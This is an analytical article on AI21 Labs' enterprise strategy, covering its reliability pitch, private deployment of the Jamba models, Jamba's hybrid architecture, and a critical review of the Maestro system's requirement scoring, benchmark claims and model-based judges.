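# AI21 Labs' enterprise strategy: reliability, private deployment and the Maestro system

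## Reliability as the thing AI21 sells

AI21 Labs is an Israeli artificial-intelligence company that sells software to businesses. It was founded in 2017 by Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford; Ori Goshen, a serial entrepreneur; and Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who had co-founded Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. Its first product, Wordtune (2020), was a writing assistant for the general public. In 2021 it released Jurassic-1, a language model that outside developers could build on. In March 2024 it released Jamba, the first of a family of models whose parameters anyone may download. Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024) introduced the model in *Jamba*. Maestro, which AI21 announced in March 2025, is a system that plans a task, assigns the work to one or more models (AI21's own or a competitor's) and checks the results.

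AI21 moved away from consumers as writing assistants multiplied. Shoham said in a spring 2026 interview, Calcalist's *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*, that competing for consumers takes enormous investment, "so that is not our game". AI21 offered corporate customers dependability, so investment analysts at Contrary Research, in *AI21 Labs*, placed it in "a narrow, high-reliability segment". Investors had put in about $636 million by July 2026, according to Meir Orbach's *After layoffs of more than 60% of employees* (2026), but by then AI21 had cut its staff from 180 to 70 and Shashua was leaving.

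A language model is a program that has learned from a huge quantity of text to predict which words come next; it answers a question by doing this repeatedly. A hallucination is a fluent answer, or part of one, that is false or made up. Grounding means basing an answer on documents or search results, so that someone can check it. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages, say in a bank's policy manual, and gives them to the model along with the question. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a search engine or a payment system, and permission to take several steps towards a goal. People use the word loosely, and Shoham warned in a July 2025 op-ed for Calcalist that it might "lose its meaning" before the technology matured. Reliability is how consistently a system gives acceptable output on the task at hand, not how good its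 best output is.

### "Prompt and pray"

The fullest statement of the company's case is an article for Fortune in February 2025, Shoham's *AI ‘prompt and pray’ hasn’t cut it in the enterprise*. The phrase is his description of a company that sends a question to a language model and can only hope for a good answer. Put together with his later interviews, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Language models make mistakes, and nobody can tell in advance when.
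2. A business cannot live with even occasional nonsense.
3. Better models will not cure this on their own.
4. A system built around the model can.

AI21 launched such a system the following month, so the argument is also a sales pitch. It deserves a hearing anyway.

Shoham attributes the mistakes to the fact that a model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, so its answers are often clever and occasionally ridiculous. He expected models never to do arithmetic as reliably as a Hewlett-Packard calculator from the 1970s. This reasoning is a bit hasty, because a distribution can put 99.999% of its weight on the right answer, and an operator can turn off random sampling so that a model gives much the same answer every time, right or wrong. Shoham has to show that models make mistakes where nobody expects them, and his anecdotes support this better than the probability theory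 does. He is an amateur sculptor and once asked Gemini and ChatGPT whether a certain stone was natural. Both gave persuasive arguments about its shape, its hairlines and its supposed name, and he tells the story as an example of convincing error.

Byron Cook, a computer scientist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), accepts that models hallucinate by nature but objects to treating this simply as a defect. In *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic*, Cook (2025) calls hallucination "their greatest asset" because the same process lets a model connect distant ideas, though he adds that it can become a curse. If he is right, a buyer who suppresses every surprising output also loses some of the model's value. It would be better to let the model guess and catch the bad guesses afterwards, an approach that suits AI21's product.

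In a March 2025 interview with Globes (*Yoav Shoham*), Shoham said that anyone in business who is brilliant 95% of the time and talks nonsense the other 5% is "dead". The figures are illustrative, not measured. The claim is false as a general rule, because plenty of work can tolerate one bad result in twenty if the bad one does little harm or somebody spots it. Examples include a first draft, a list of ideas, and a caption that an editor reads before it goes online. Shoham more or less concedes this. He told Calcalist that a sculptor who mistakes chalk for flint loses little, while a surgeon who operates on wrong information does great harm. He made the same contrast between a student and a doctor in a conference talk (Calcalist, *AI will become another employee*).

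A firm can't judge an error rate without knowing the cost of the errors that get through. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L*, a reviewer catches a share *d* of the wrong answers, and reviewing each answer costs *c*. At a 5% error rate, the expected cost per answer is *c* + 0.05 × (1 − *d*) × *L*. If *L* is $10 and no one reviews the answers, that is 50 cents, which many firms would pay to save a clerk ten minutes. If *L* is $100,000, a reviewer who catches 99% of the errors still leaves an expected loss of $50 per answer, plus the cost of the review.

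Shoham told Globes that readers don't notice errors in long, well-written text. If a reviewer has to redo the work to find a mistake, the company saves nothing. The French retailer Fnac, one of the customers he likes to mention, seems to have taken these costs into account. It began by automating product descriptions and let the technology answer customers' questions about their purchases only after gaining confidence in it.

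As evidence that businesses hold back from deploying generative AI, Shoham wrote in Fortune, citing an AWS study, that only 6% of enterprise generative-AI projects reach production. He told Globes that inaccurate models were the main reason. The figure appears to come from a survey behind AWS's *CDO Agenda 2024*, which questioned 334 chief data officers and people in equivalent posts in the summer of 2023. According to CX Dive, 6% of the executives had one or more uses of generative AI in production at their organizations. This is a share of organizations, so it doesn't measure how many projects fail. A company with forty abandoned pilots and one live chatbot would count toward the 6%. The figure was also about a year and a half old when AI21 used it in 2025, and it dates from less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when low deployment was unsurprising. The executives' top obstacles were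 data quality, finding a suitable use and a lack of guardrails, and only the last is close to Shoham's explanation.

Why wouldn't better models solve the problem? In early 2025 the obvious candidates were reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which developers make by training an existing language model further, so that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Shoham proposed calling them "large musing models". He complained that they search the enormous space of possible chains badly, that they cannot separate sound reasoning from text that merely looks likely, and that they cannot match the time and money they spend to the difficulty of the problem. (He mentions o1 "thinking" for 30 minutes, at a cost of several dollars.)

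The complaints about search and soundness describe the models of that time, and Shoham gives no reason why further training could not keep reducing these faults. A model's maker can add spending controls as well as anyone else can. His broader claim, that models "will always have some degree of inaccuracy", is surely true but too weak to support the conclusion. A model that goes from one error in twenty to one in ten thousand is still inaccurate to some degree, but most offices would find it accurate enough. Newer models do follow detailed instructions better, which is a problem for AI21 because it sells a remedy for models that follow them poorly.

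When Globes asked whether Jamba ever made mistakes, Shoham answered "almost zero errors" at the organizations using it. If the model achieves that by itself, better models are a cure after all, which weakens his position. If it needs other software around it, the result comes from the whole system. He gave no error count that would help settle the question, and his example was One Zero, a digital bank that Shashua co-founded, according to AI21's *Our Mission* page.

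One part of the claim still holds. Shoham's list of shortcomings includes a lack of access to recent or proprietary data. Training can't teach a model what a customer's balance was this morning, so something outside the model has to fetch it.

In what Shoham calls an AI system, an "intelligent orchestrator" uses the model for language, a search engine for current facts, a calculator for sums and ordinary code for anything with fixed rules, with checks along the way. This is clearly right for sums, because a calculator does not share the model's weaknesses. But Shoham's main example is a financial analyst who wants scenarios for a company's future, with probabilities, and no calculator can confirm those. The checker will probably be another language model, or the same one, and it may have the same weakness that caused the mistake.

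Views also differ on who should design the orchestration. Shoham observed that enterprises already embed their models in larger systems, which people mostly assemble by hand, and he promised AI that would help build and run them. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt and Pray* uses his slogan but recommends nearly the opposite. It would move business rules out of prompts and into structured automation, leaving the model to handle conversation. It argues that agents that chain model calls together as they go are too unreliable for production. On this view, an AI planner brings back the unpredictability that the system should remove. Shoham expected the technology to be mature enough for a major role in business by the end of 2025, but in spring 2026 he told Calcalist that the distance to systems people can trust was "still significant".

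### Twenty steps at 95%

Shoham said in his conference talk that errors become more serious in multi-step processes, and this is where the case for a system is strongest. Suppose an agent must complete *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure spoils the result. The run then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.95, a ten-step run succeeds about 60% of the time and a twenty-step run about 36%. For a twenty-step run to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.74% of the time, which is roughly one twentieth of the original error rate.

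A checker can inspect each result before the next step begins and allow one retry if it rejects the result. If the checker is perfect and the retry has an independent 95% chance of success, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. In practice, checkers miss errors, and retries often repeat the original mistake, because a model that misread a contract clause may well misread it again. The table varies these conditions, always assuming that the checker never rejects good work.

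| | One step | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 95% | 60% | 36% |
| Perfect check, fresh retry | 99.75% | 98% | 95% |
| Check misses a fifth of the errors, fresh retry | 98.8% | 89% | 79% |
| Perfect check, but half of the retries fail | 97.5% | 78% | 60% |

The gain depends heavily on how good the check is and on whether the second attempt is independent of the first. A model that made half as many errors per step would give a buyer exactly the results in the bottom row without any checking.

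The assumption most open to doubt is that steps fail independently. If the same awkward inputs cause errors at every step, failures are concentrated in a few runs and the others succeed. In the extreme case, where one input in twenty makes every step fail and the rest cause no failures, a twenty-step run still succeeds 95% of the time. Retrying also has limits. An agent can rewrite a draft email, but if it has paid the wrong supplier, trying again doesn't reverse the payment. Even when retrying fails, a good check lets the agent stop and call a person, and a business can plan for failures it can detect.

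### Reliable, accurate, grounded, safe

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right on some set of questions. Two assistants at a bank can each be right 95% of the time and still differ in how far the bank can depend on them. If one gets every question about foreign currency wrong and everything else right, the bank can send currency questions to its staff and depend on the assistant for the rest. If the other makes its mistakes at random, the bank can't fully depend on it for any kind of question. Grounding is a separate property, since an answer that faithfully repeats last year's fee schedule is grounded but wrong.

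Safety, in the sense of preventing harm by capable systems, can conflict with reliability. A system that writes a convincing fraud email every time a criminal asks is perfectly reliable but unsafe. The two overlap when the mistake itself causes harm, as with the surgeon, and Shoham mostly talks about this part of safety. He told Globes that his biggest concern is "not that AI is too smart, but that it's too dumb". He respects Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who left Google to warn about AI, but disagrees with him. Shoham considers it an open question whether machines can rival human intelligence, and he calls going from there to the end of humanity "a stretch".

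Every gain in reliability makes the world a little safer if the danger is stupidity, but may make matters worse if the danger is a capable system in the wrong hands or one with aims its operators never intended. Models have become far more capable since Shoham made the remark in March 2025, which gives Hinton's kind of worry more weight now. Shoham's own fears don't all fit his slogan either. In the same interview, he said that what really scares him is AI's ability to imitate people's voices and faces, a harm that comes from the technology working well.

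AI21's mission statement begins with the word "trustworthy". In Amdocs' *Beyond experimentation*, Shoham explains trust as a matter of reliability, because users can't trust a system if they don't know what it will produce. Buyers are sensible to want that predictability, but this account of trust leaves out the people affected by the system's output, who may have good reason to distrust a system that does exactly what its owner wants.

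AI21 has also written principles for its models' conduct. *Jamba-1.5* (Jamba Team, 2024), the technical report on the second generation of Jamba, describes a default "business code of conduct" with 60 tenets. The team phrased them as behaviour for the models to avoid and matched them to the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which cover areas including fairness, transparency, security and accountability. The tenets limit what a model should do for any customer, but following them doesn't ensure that it reliably does the particular job a customer is paying for, such as processing invoices.

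The two overlap somewhat. One stated aim of the code is to align a model with "company values and normative business decorum", and customers can adjust the conduct through further training or standing instructions, so part of it is also a product feature. Like AI21's later product, the code uses the idea of writing down the intended behaviour clearly enough that departures are easy to spot. The Jamba Team published no score for how well the models keep the tenets. The safety results in the report come from two public tests. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, the larger Jamba model scored 58.3, against 60.7 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On RealToxicity, where lower is better, the larger Jamba model's average toxicity was 6.7.

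## Private deployment and answers grounded in company data

When software fetches an account balance for a language model, it also sends that balance to the computer running the model, so banks are careful about who controls that computer. AI21 let customers choose where its models ran and offered tools for finding information in the customers' own documents. The company was targeting heavily regulated industries, as the analyst Nick Patience noted in *AI21 Labs Aims to Fix AI Agents’ Unreliability with Maestro* (2025). AI21 Labs gives finance and healthcare as examples in its documentation.

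### Where the software runs

Running a language model requires its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. AI21 published Jamba's weights, so customers had three options. They could send their questions to AI21's hosted service, run Jamba on machines they owned or controlled directly (on-premises), or run it in a virtual private cloud (VPC), a customer's isolated network inside a public cloud such as Amazon's.

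| | Who holds the weights | Where prompts and documents go | Who maintains the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21's hosted service | AI21 | To AI21's servers | AI21 |
| Customer's VPC | The customer, on rented machines | To the customer's own network inside the cloud | The cloud company maintains the hardware, the customer the rest |
| On-premises | The customer | Nowhere outside the customer's own network | The customer |

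AI21 Labs promises "zero data visibility for the model vendor" in private deployments. On-premises customers can check this because Jamba is a set of files they can run on a machine with no internet connection.

Amazon offers Jamba in two ways. On SageMaker, the customer rents machines by the hour and deploys the model on them. On Bedrock, AWS hosts the model and charges by the token (a word or a fragment of one). Bedrock added the models in September 2024, as AWS announced in *Jamba 1.5 family of models by AI21 Labs is now available* (2024). Google's Vertex AI Model Garden and Microsoft Azure offered Jamba for customers to deploy themselves.

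In mid-2026, Jamba 2, which AI21 had released that January, was available only from AI21 and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Google's cloud offered version 1.6, and Azure, SageMaker and Bedrock still offered version 1.5, an August 2024 release that AI21 had deprecated on its own service in May 2025. A company that wanted to run the newest model in its own environment had to download the weights and deploy it itself.

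A customer may want to keep an old version, though, because changing models can mean repeating weeks of prompt testing. AI21 deprecated Jamba 1.6 on its hosted service in August 2025, five months after releasing it. AWS moves more slowly. According to *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, it commits to keeping each model on Bedrock for at least 12 months, but it still decides when to remove the model, and its *Jamba 1.5 Mini* page now lists an end-of-life date for that model. The Chinese version of AWS's policy, *模型生命周期*, describes a "Legacy" period before the end-of-life date, when new customers can't use the model and inactive ones may lose access. A downloaded copy has no end date, which helps reliability because a customer's earlier tests remain valid as long as the model and its settings stay the same.

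### Why Jamba suited private use

A customer that deploys a model privately pays for its own graphics processors (GPUs), and long documents fill their memory quickly. Jamba can process 256K (262,144) tokens at once, which is several hundred pages. It needs unusually little memory for this because Lieber and colleagues built it from a mix of two kinds of layer.

Most language models are Transformers, whose attention layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the software keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every attention layer. This store is the KV cache, and its size in bytes is

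2 × *A* × *d* × *T* × *b*

where *A* is the number of attention layers, *d* the length of each list, *T* the number of tokens and *b* the number of bytes per number. A Mamba layer, by contrast, keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so its memory doesn't grow with the document. The first Jamba had 32 layers, and only one in eight used attention. The published cache sizes correspond to lists of 1,024 numbers at 2 bytes each, which gives the following sum:

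1. One attention layer stores 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per token.
2. Over 262,144 tokens, that comes to 1 GB per attention layer.
3. Jamba has four attention layers, so its cache takes 4 GB.
4. With attention in all 32 layers the cache would take 32 GB, which is the figure for Mixtral, a model of similar size from the French company Mistral.

Jamba's 52 billion parameters take up about 52 GB at one byte each. That leaves room on an 80 GB GPU for a 4 GB cache, but not for a 32 GB one. In practice, Lieber and colleagues fitted about 140,000 tokens on one such GPU rather than the full 256K, presumably because processing the text also needs working memory. With Mixtral, they fitted half as many tokens.

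The team's tests on small models support keeping some attention layers. It trained attention-only, Mamba-only and hybrid models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, and tested them on labelling film reviews as positive or negative. The attention-only model scored 84.1, the Mamba-only model 48.8 and the hybrid 90.9. The Mamba-only model often gave answers such as "Very Good" or "3/10" instead of the required labels. The researchers suspected that without attention a model has trouble picking up a pattern from its prompt, which would be a serious weakness in a product meant to answer from supplied documents.

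The design saves money, but there is little sign that it improves answers. On four GPUs, with 128,000 tokens of input, Jamba produced text three times as fast as Mixtral. But the two models scored almost the same on five sets of questions about long documents, with Jamba averaging about 0.44 and Mixtral about 0.43, where 1 is perfect. On the set about legal contracts, Jamba did slightly worse, scoring 0.44 against Mixtral's 0.46.

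The memory saving also depends on how the customer uses the model. According to *Jamba-1.5*, Jamba Large needs 9 GB of cache at 256K tokens, while Llama 3.1 70B needs 80 GB. But Jamba Large has 398 billion parameters and Llama has 70 billion. At one byte per parameter, processing a single document of that length would take about 407 GB with Jamba and 150 GB with Llama. Each document processed at the same time needs its own cache, so Jamba uses less memory overall only when it handles about five or more at once. A bank with hundreds of analysts might well reach that number, but a small law firm probably wouldn't.

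According to AI21 Labs' documentation, the full-precision weights are 97 GB for Jamba Mini and 743 GB for Jamba Large. After quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, Mini runs on one 80 GB GPU with prompts of up to about 100,000 tokens, and Large runs on eight such GPUs in one machine. Customers can also train the models further on their own data, which takes one or two of these GPUs for Mini with economical methods and eight for Large. A 3-billion-parameter version is small enough to run on a laptop or phone.

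The licence changed between versions. Lieber and colleagues released the first Jamba under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it, including commercially. However, they warned against using it in production without further work, because it had no moderation and no training in following instructions. For the 1.5 models, which did have instruction training, AI21 wrote its own Jamba Open Model License. This licence requires users to follow AI21's terms of service and a set of usage guidelines, which AI21 may update. Under the guidelines, a person must check each machine-written post before it goes to a public audience of more than 100, and an application with more than 100 monthly users must let them report harmful text. AI21 wrote these rules with its hosted platform in mind, so a company running its own copy would want a lawyer to work out how far they apply.

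### Looking things up in company documents

Wherever the model runs, something has to fetch the facts it lacks. Maestro does this mainly through file search and web search.

Maestro can search a company's files only after they are added to its File Library, which holds up to 1 GB of PDF, Word, web, Markdown and plain-text documents. The software extracts the text, cuts it into segments and turns each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. File search retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the question. According to AI21 Labs' *Create run*, a developer can restrict the search to particular files or to files with a certain label, such as "technical". Otherwise, Maestro may use any file in the library.

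The developer similarly restricts Maestro's web search to a list of addresses. In AI21's example, a summary of the day's markets draws only on Reuters and Yahoo Finance. This excludes forums and spam, but it can also exclude the only site that has the answer.

AI21 built data connectors that copy documents in from other systems, so companies don't have to upload files by hand. Enterprise customers can connect SharePoint, Google Drive, OneDrive, Dropbox, Box, Amazon S3, Confluence, Notion, Microsoft Teams, ServiceNow, Zendesk and Intercom. The Google Drive connector also picks up later edits, which helps keep answers current. A connector for public websites is open to everyone, but it reads only the first 100 links in a site map.

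Maestro can also query a live system without copying its data in advance, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. But AI21's hosted version accepts only servers with a public, encrypted web address, so a company has to make part of an internal system reachable from the internet.

Maestro returns a list of sources with its answer if the developer requests one. Each entry contains the passage, the file name or web address, and a score. This is much better than asking a model to write its own references. AI21 Labs warns that language models "have been known to invent citations" and recommends its retrieval system to anyone who needs reliable ones. When software copies a reference from a search result, the document exists, but the answer can still be wrong because the search may have missed a newer document or the model may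 have misread this one. In AI21's example, the list applies to the whole answer, so a reader who doubts one sentence has to work out which passage, if any, supports it.

The benefit of grounding answers in company data is hard to judge from AI21's own demonstration. The user asks about an air conditioner that displays the code "Ch" and won't start. Without the manual, Jamba's answer is that the compressor is preheating, which takes 2.5 hours, or 6 hours after installation. With the manual and a list of requirements for the answer, Maestro gives a longer, better-organized reply containing the same two figures. Both figures were already in the question, so the comparison can't show that the manual made the answer more accurate. AI21 criticizes the first answer for lacking sources, but the second, as printed, cites none either. Maestro's reply also lists a faulty sensor and a phase error as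 possible causes, which may come from the manual or from the requirements, since the requirements mention sensor readings and phase conditions.

### Who still sees the data

"Private" can mean several things when a system has more than one part. For example, a company using AI21's hosted Maestro may supply its own access key for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This gives the company more control in one way, because it deals with the model's provider under its own account. But the question still goes first to AI21, which uses the key to call the outside model on the customer's behalf. AI21 must also send any passages that file search has found, or the model couldn't use them. Two outside companies therefore handle the text, whereas a direct call to the model would involve only one.

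Customers can also use outside models through AI21's account without providing a key, or let Maestro choose the model. Customers with confidential material should name the model themselves, because the choice may determine which company receives the data. Web searches need similar care, since a search for a takeover target's debts may reveal the planned takeover even if no document leaves the company's systems.

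In December 2025 AI21 began letting customers run Maestro in their own part of Amazon's cloud, without AI21's servers (AI21 Labs, *AI21 Launches Maestro on Amazon VPC*, 2025). Customers could call models through Bedrock and search company documents through Amazon's Bedrock Knowledge Bases. AI21 named one early customer, Educa Edtech, an education group whose students use the system to make podcasts, summaries and study materials. Educa's chief information officer was enthusiastic, but AI21 published no error rates.

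In this setup Maestro runs inside the customer's network, but each prompt goes to Bedrock, where AWS operates the model. This is a modest extra risk for a company that already keeps its records on AWS, because it adds no new cloud provider. A company whose rules forbid any outside processing can't use it. The customer also gives up control over the model's version, since AWS decides when to retire it. The only Jamba models on Bedrock were from 2024, so a customer who wanted a recent model would have had to choose another developer's. By then AI21 was selling private orchestration, which guarantees the customer less than a private model does.

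A company that had downloaded Jamba before AI21 stopped selling models in 2026 could keep using its copy, and its data stayed as confidential as before. Customers who relied on AI21's servers had no such protection against a change of strategy. But the company with its own copy now had to do all the maintenance. In mid-2026, AI21 Labs still recommended running Jamba on versions of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, that dated from late 2024 to spring 2025. Those versions lack later security fixes, but upgrading means testing the whole system again.

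Private deployment does not make the answers correct. AI21 warns that Jamba's responses are "sometimes inconsistent, contradictory, or contain seemingly random sentences", and the same weights will make the same kinds of mistake on a bank's own servers as on AI21's. Jamba's training data also ends in 2024. A private customer can connect a search system to supply newer facts, but will have to test how often the model misreads them.

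## How Maestro checks and repairs an answer

Maestro takes over part of that testing. A customer writes down the conditions that an answer must meet, and the software scores each answer against them and tries to repair any that fall short. AI21 calls the checked result "validated output". The company announced Maestro on 10 March 2025 and opened it to users on 8 July. According to release notes from AI21 Labs (2025), customers could combine these conditions with file search and web search only from 18 September. For the first ten weeks after it opened to users, the product apparently couldn't apply them to answers drawn from a company's own documents.

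AI21 Labs' *Data Extraction and Structured Output* gives an example of the kind of mistake the company had in mind. A chat model was told to extract trip details from a conversation, infer nothing, and write "NA" for anything incomplete. The date in the conversation had no year, but the model added 2023. With Maestro, the developer lists such rules separately from the prompt, as requirements written in plain language.

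### The cycle

AI21 Labs' *Walkthrough Guide* sets out four steps:

1. A model writes an answer.
2. Maestro scores the answer on each requirement, from 0 to 1.
3. Maestro revises the answer to fix whatever scored below 1.
4. The scoring and fixing repeat until the answer meets every requirement or the budget runs out.

A run can have up to ten requirements of up to 128 words each. That is enough for a product description, but a customer would have to condense a long rulebook to make it fit. AI21's code of conduct for Jamba has 60 tenets, so enforcing all of them would mean fitting six into each requirement.

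AI21 advises against requirements that are vague ("Make it good"), contradictory ("Be brief but very detailed") or unmeasurable ("Be creative and original"). Its own sample requirements don't quite follow this advice. One is "Use a friendly tone", which seems about as hard to measure as creativity. Another asks Maestro to base a market summary on verifiable data from reliable sources, which nobody can score from the summary alone.

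The budget is a setting with three levels:

| Budget | Approximate time | What AI21 Labs says the run does |
|---|---|---|
| Low (the default) | 20 seconds | One step, with minimal effort |
| Medium | 60 seconds | Several steps, with moderate effort |
| High | 100 seconds | Several strategies, each with several steps |

Twenty seconds is a long wait on a customer-service call but hardly matters in an overnight batch of product descriptions. A low-budget run takes only one step, so it presumably leaves little room to repeat the cycle.

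By default, Maestro uses the low budget and reports on the requirements only if the developer asks, according to AI21 Labs' *Run object*. A developer who doesn't ask may not know that an answer failed a requirement.

### A smartphone review

The report contains an overall score, the reason the run stopped, and a score for each requirement with a short explanation of any shortfall. In AI21's example, Maestro writes a smartphone review on the low budget. The review must have 200 to 250 words, include sections for pros and cons, and end with a rating in stars. The first two requirements score 1.0. The third scores 0.6, because the review ends with "4 out of 5" instead of ★★★★☆. The overall score is 0.67, and the reason for stopping is "Budget exhausted".

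The average of the three scores is (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.87. The reported 0.67 appears to be two thirds, the share of requirements that the review met in full. AI21 also counts two out of three in its commentary on the example, though it gives no formula. If that is the rule, narrowly missing a requirement lowers the score as much as failing it completely, and a review with no rating at all would also have received 0.67.

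Developers can mark a requirement as mandatory, which sets the overall score to 0 if the answer doesn't fully meet it. This matters more as the number of requirements grows, because each failure lowers the score less. With ten requirements, one failure would leave an overall score of 0.9, whether the answer was slightly too stiff or named a client it should have kept secret. A customer who wants to automatically block answers that reveal the client's name would need to make that requirement mandatory or use the separate scores instead of the overall one.

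A line of ordinary code could fix the mistake in the example by turning "4 out of 5" into stars. For requirements like this one, a company may not need a model to make the repair.

### Plans and simulations

The launch material promised much more than this cycle. AI21 Labs' press release, *AI21 Introduces Maestro, the World’s First AI Planning and Orchestration System* (2025), described a framework that plans solutions and "learns the enterprise environment". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI21 debuts Maestro AI planning and orchestration system* (2025), Maestro breaks a complex task into smaller ones, runs simulations to find an efficient way to handle the request, and picks the approach most likely to give a correct response. AI21 Labs' product page, *AI21 Maestro*, mentions "offline simulations" through which agents learn a customer's data. None of these accounts explains what Maestro simulates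 or how it estimates the chance of success.

Belfer (2025), an AI21 employee, described a simplified version of Maestro in the conference talk *Real AI Agents Need Planning, Not Just Prompting*. This version generates several candidate answers, a technique called best-of-N, either from one model with the randomness turned up or from different models. It drops the weak candidates and uses the budget to repair the promising ones. For harder tasks, it compares several routes by expected cost, time and probability of success, follows one or more, and then selects the best result or combines several.

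This is a sensible design, but customers can see little of it through the documented programming interface. They can choose the model, tools and budget, but the closest they get to controlling the planning is choosing the high budget, which uses "multiple execution strategies". A finished run can include the answer, sources, tool calls and requirement scores, but the documentation lists no field for the plan, so a developer who uses only the interface can check the scoring but not most of the planning. AI21 may show the plan elsewhere, since SiliconANGLE reported that Maestro logs every step and AI21 promises visual execution graphs on its product page.

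Ori Goshen, AI21's co-chief executive, also promised that Maestro would answer a question and "say what its level of reliability is", according to Globes' *AI21 launches Maestro planning and orchestration system*. The requirement scores measure something narrower, so a market summary can score 1 for tone, length and format even if every share price in it is wrong.

### What rose by 50%?

AI21's main public evidence for the cycle comes from IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, an IBM paper that extends the test, reports that IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three instructions (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025). A short program can check whether an answer follows each instruction, such as "Answer with at least 50 words", so the scores don't depend on a model's judgment.

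Learn Prompting's *AI21 Labs Introduced Maestro* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 85% on its own and 91.9% with Maestro. Failures fell by about 46%, from about 15 to 8.1 in every hundred, which is a solid improvement if the extra time and money are acceptable.

The press release, however, claimed that Maestro raised the accuracy of GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 "by up to 50%" on complex tasks with several requirements. This can't describe GPT-4o's accuracy on IFEval, which was already 85% without Maestro. Accuracy can rise by half only if it starts at 67% or lower, and by 50 percentage points only if it starts at 50% or lower. The writers might instead have meant the reduction in errors, which is close to 50% on IFEval.

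SiliconANGLE attributed the figure to internal tests. The most likely candidate is a set of tasks AI21 built from customer data, which Belfer mentioned separately from IFEval. He said Maestro did better on these tasks than a single call to a model, but he didn't say by how much, so the match is a guess. Tasks from real customers may well be more relevant to a buyer than IFEval, but outsiders can't repeat a test on private data. The figure was also given as "up to", so it describes only the best result.

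According to the release, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also scored above 95% with Maestro. The release didn't name the test or give a score for o3-mini alone, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The figure probably comes from IFEval, since Belfer included o3-mini among his IFEval results. SiliconANGLE paraphrased it as a claim that models like o3-mini could answer more than 95% of prompts correctly. That is a much bigger claim, because a completely false answer passes an IFEval instruction to write at least 50 words if it is long enough.

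The FRAMES test, whose questions require facts from several documents, comes closer to measuring correctness. Learn Prompting reported scores of 75% for Maestro, 69% for OpenAI's Assistants API and 59% for a system built with LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data. But these systems may differ in how they search as well as how they check answers, so Maestro's lead can't be credited to the repair cycle alone.

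AI21 promised "guaranteed quality" in the same release, but the customers it quoted were more careful. The head of Wix, which makes website-building software, said Maestro "could be a key factor", and the insurance-software company Applied Systems called it "a promising step". In its *Quick Start*, AI21 still writes that Maestro "ensures" that outputs meet the requirements. Yet according to the documentation, a run can stop either because the answer gets a perfect score or because the budget runs out, and in the second case the customer can receive an answer that Maestro has marked as deficient. AI21 could therefore guarantee that Maestro checks every answer, but not that every answer passes, and even a perfect score can be wrong if the checker makes a mistake.

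### The judge is a model too

Code can count words or stars, but deciding whether a tone is formal or a brand is mentioned positively takes judgment. One component of Maestro uses a language model to make those judgments.

Thomas Ferraz and colleagues described an earlier version of this arrangement in 2024, called DeCRIM, short for "decompose, critique and refine". It splits a request into separate constraints, uses a critic model to check for any that the answer breaks, and rewrites the answer to meet them. In Maestro, the developer lists the constraints instead, so the software can't overlook one while splitting up the request. Ferraz and colleagues found that even weak criticism helped a model from Mistral, and that strong criticism let open models outperform GPT-4.

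Elder and colleagues at IBM measured how much a weak judge reduces the benefit of rewriting answers. They gave several open models between two and ten instructions at a time; ten is also Maestro's limit. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B followed 88% of the instructions when there were two and 66% when there were ten. The researchers then had it rewrite each ten-instruction answer five times and used a model judge to pick the best version, which raised the rate to 70%. When the test's own checking programs picked the version instead, the rate reached 75%. The model judge was right 73% of the time, and its mistakes lost about half of the possible improvement.

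Even 70% is far below a perfect score in Maestro. If a model met each of ten requirements independently 70% of the time, only about 3% of its answers would meet them all. The researchers also found that part of the decline came from conflicting instructions, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. A bigger budget can't do much about those conflicts, and AI21 also warns customers that conflicting requirements may be impossible to fulfil.

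Elder and colleagues also found that telling the model why it had broken an instruction made its repairs slightly worse, which surprised them. If Maestro passes its written reasons to the model doing the repair, AI21 should test whether they help. With ten instructions, 7 of the 538 rewritten answers no longer addressed the original question, although the first drafts had. The study used older open models rather than Maestro, so AI21's results may be better, but the same problems could occur.

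LLM judges seem to be especially poor at rejecting bad answers. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, by Ahmed, Sahai and Leong, tested 14 models as judges of model-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The judges recognized more than 96% of the correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of the incorrect ones. Suppose that 85% of a system's answers are good, and that its judge approves 96% of the good ones and 75% of the bad ones. Then 88% of the approved answers are good, only slightly more than the 85% without a check. Judging feedback on code is harder than checking for a bulleted list, so Maestro should do better on simple requirements. But if its judge wrongly gives an answer full marks, the cycle stops, and raising the budget won't help.

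In April 2026, AI21 reported a fault in Maestro's judge. Avraham's *All that glitters* tested the judge on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects. Epoch AI describes the best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, as 500 bug-fixing problems from twelve Python projects, each with the original human-written fix, called the gold patch, and tests that show whether a new fix works. The judge tended to favour short, clean, focused fixes that looked like gold patches over less polished ones that actually worked.

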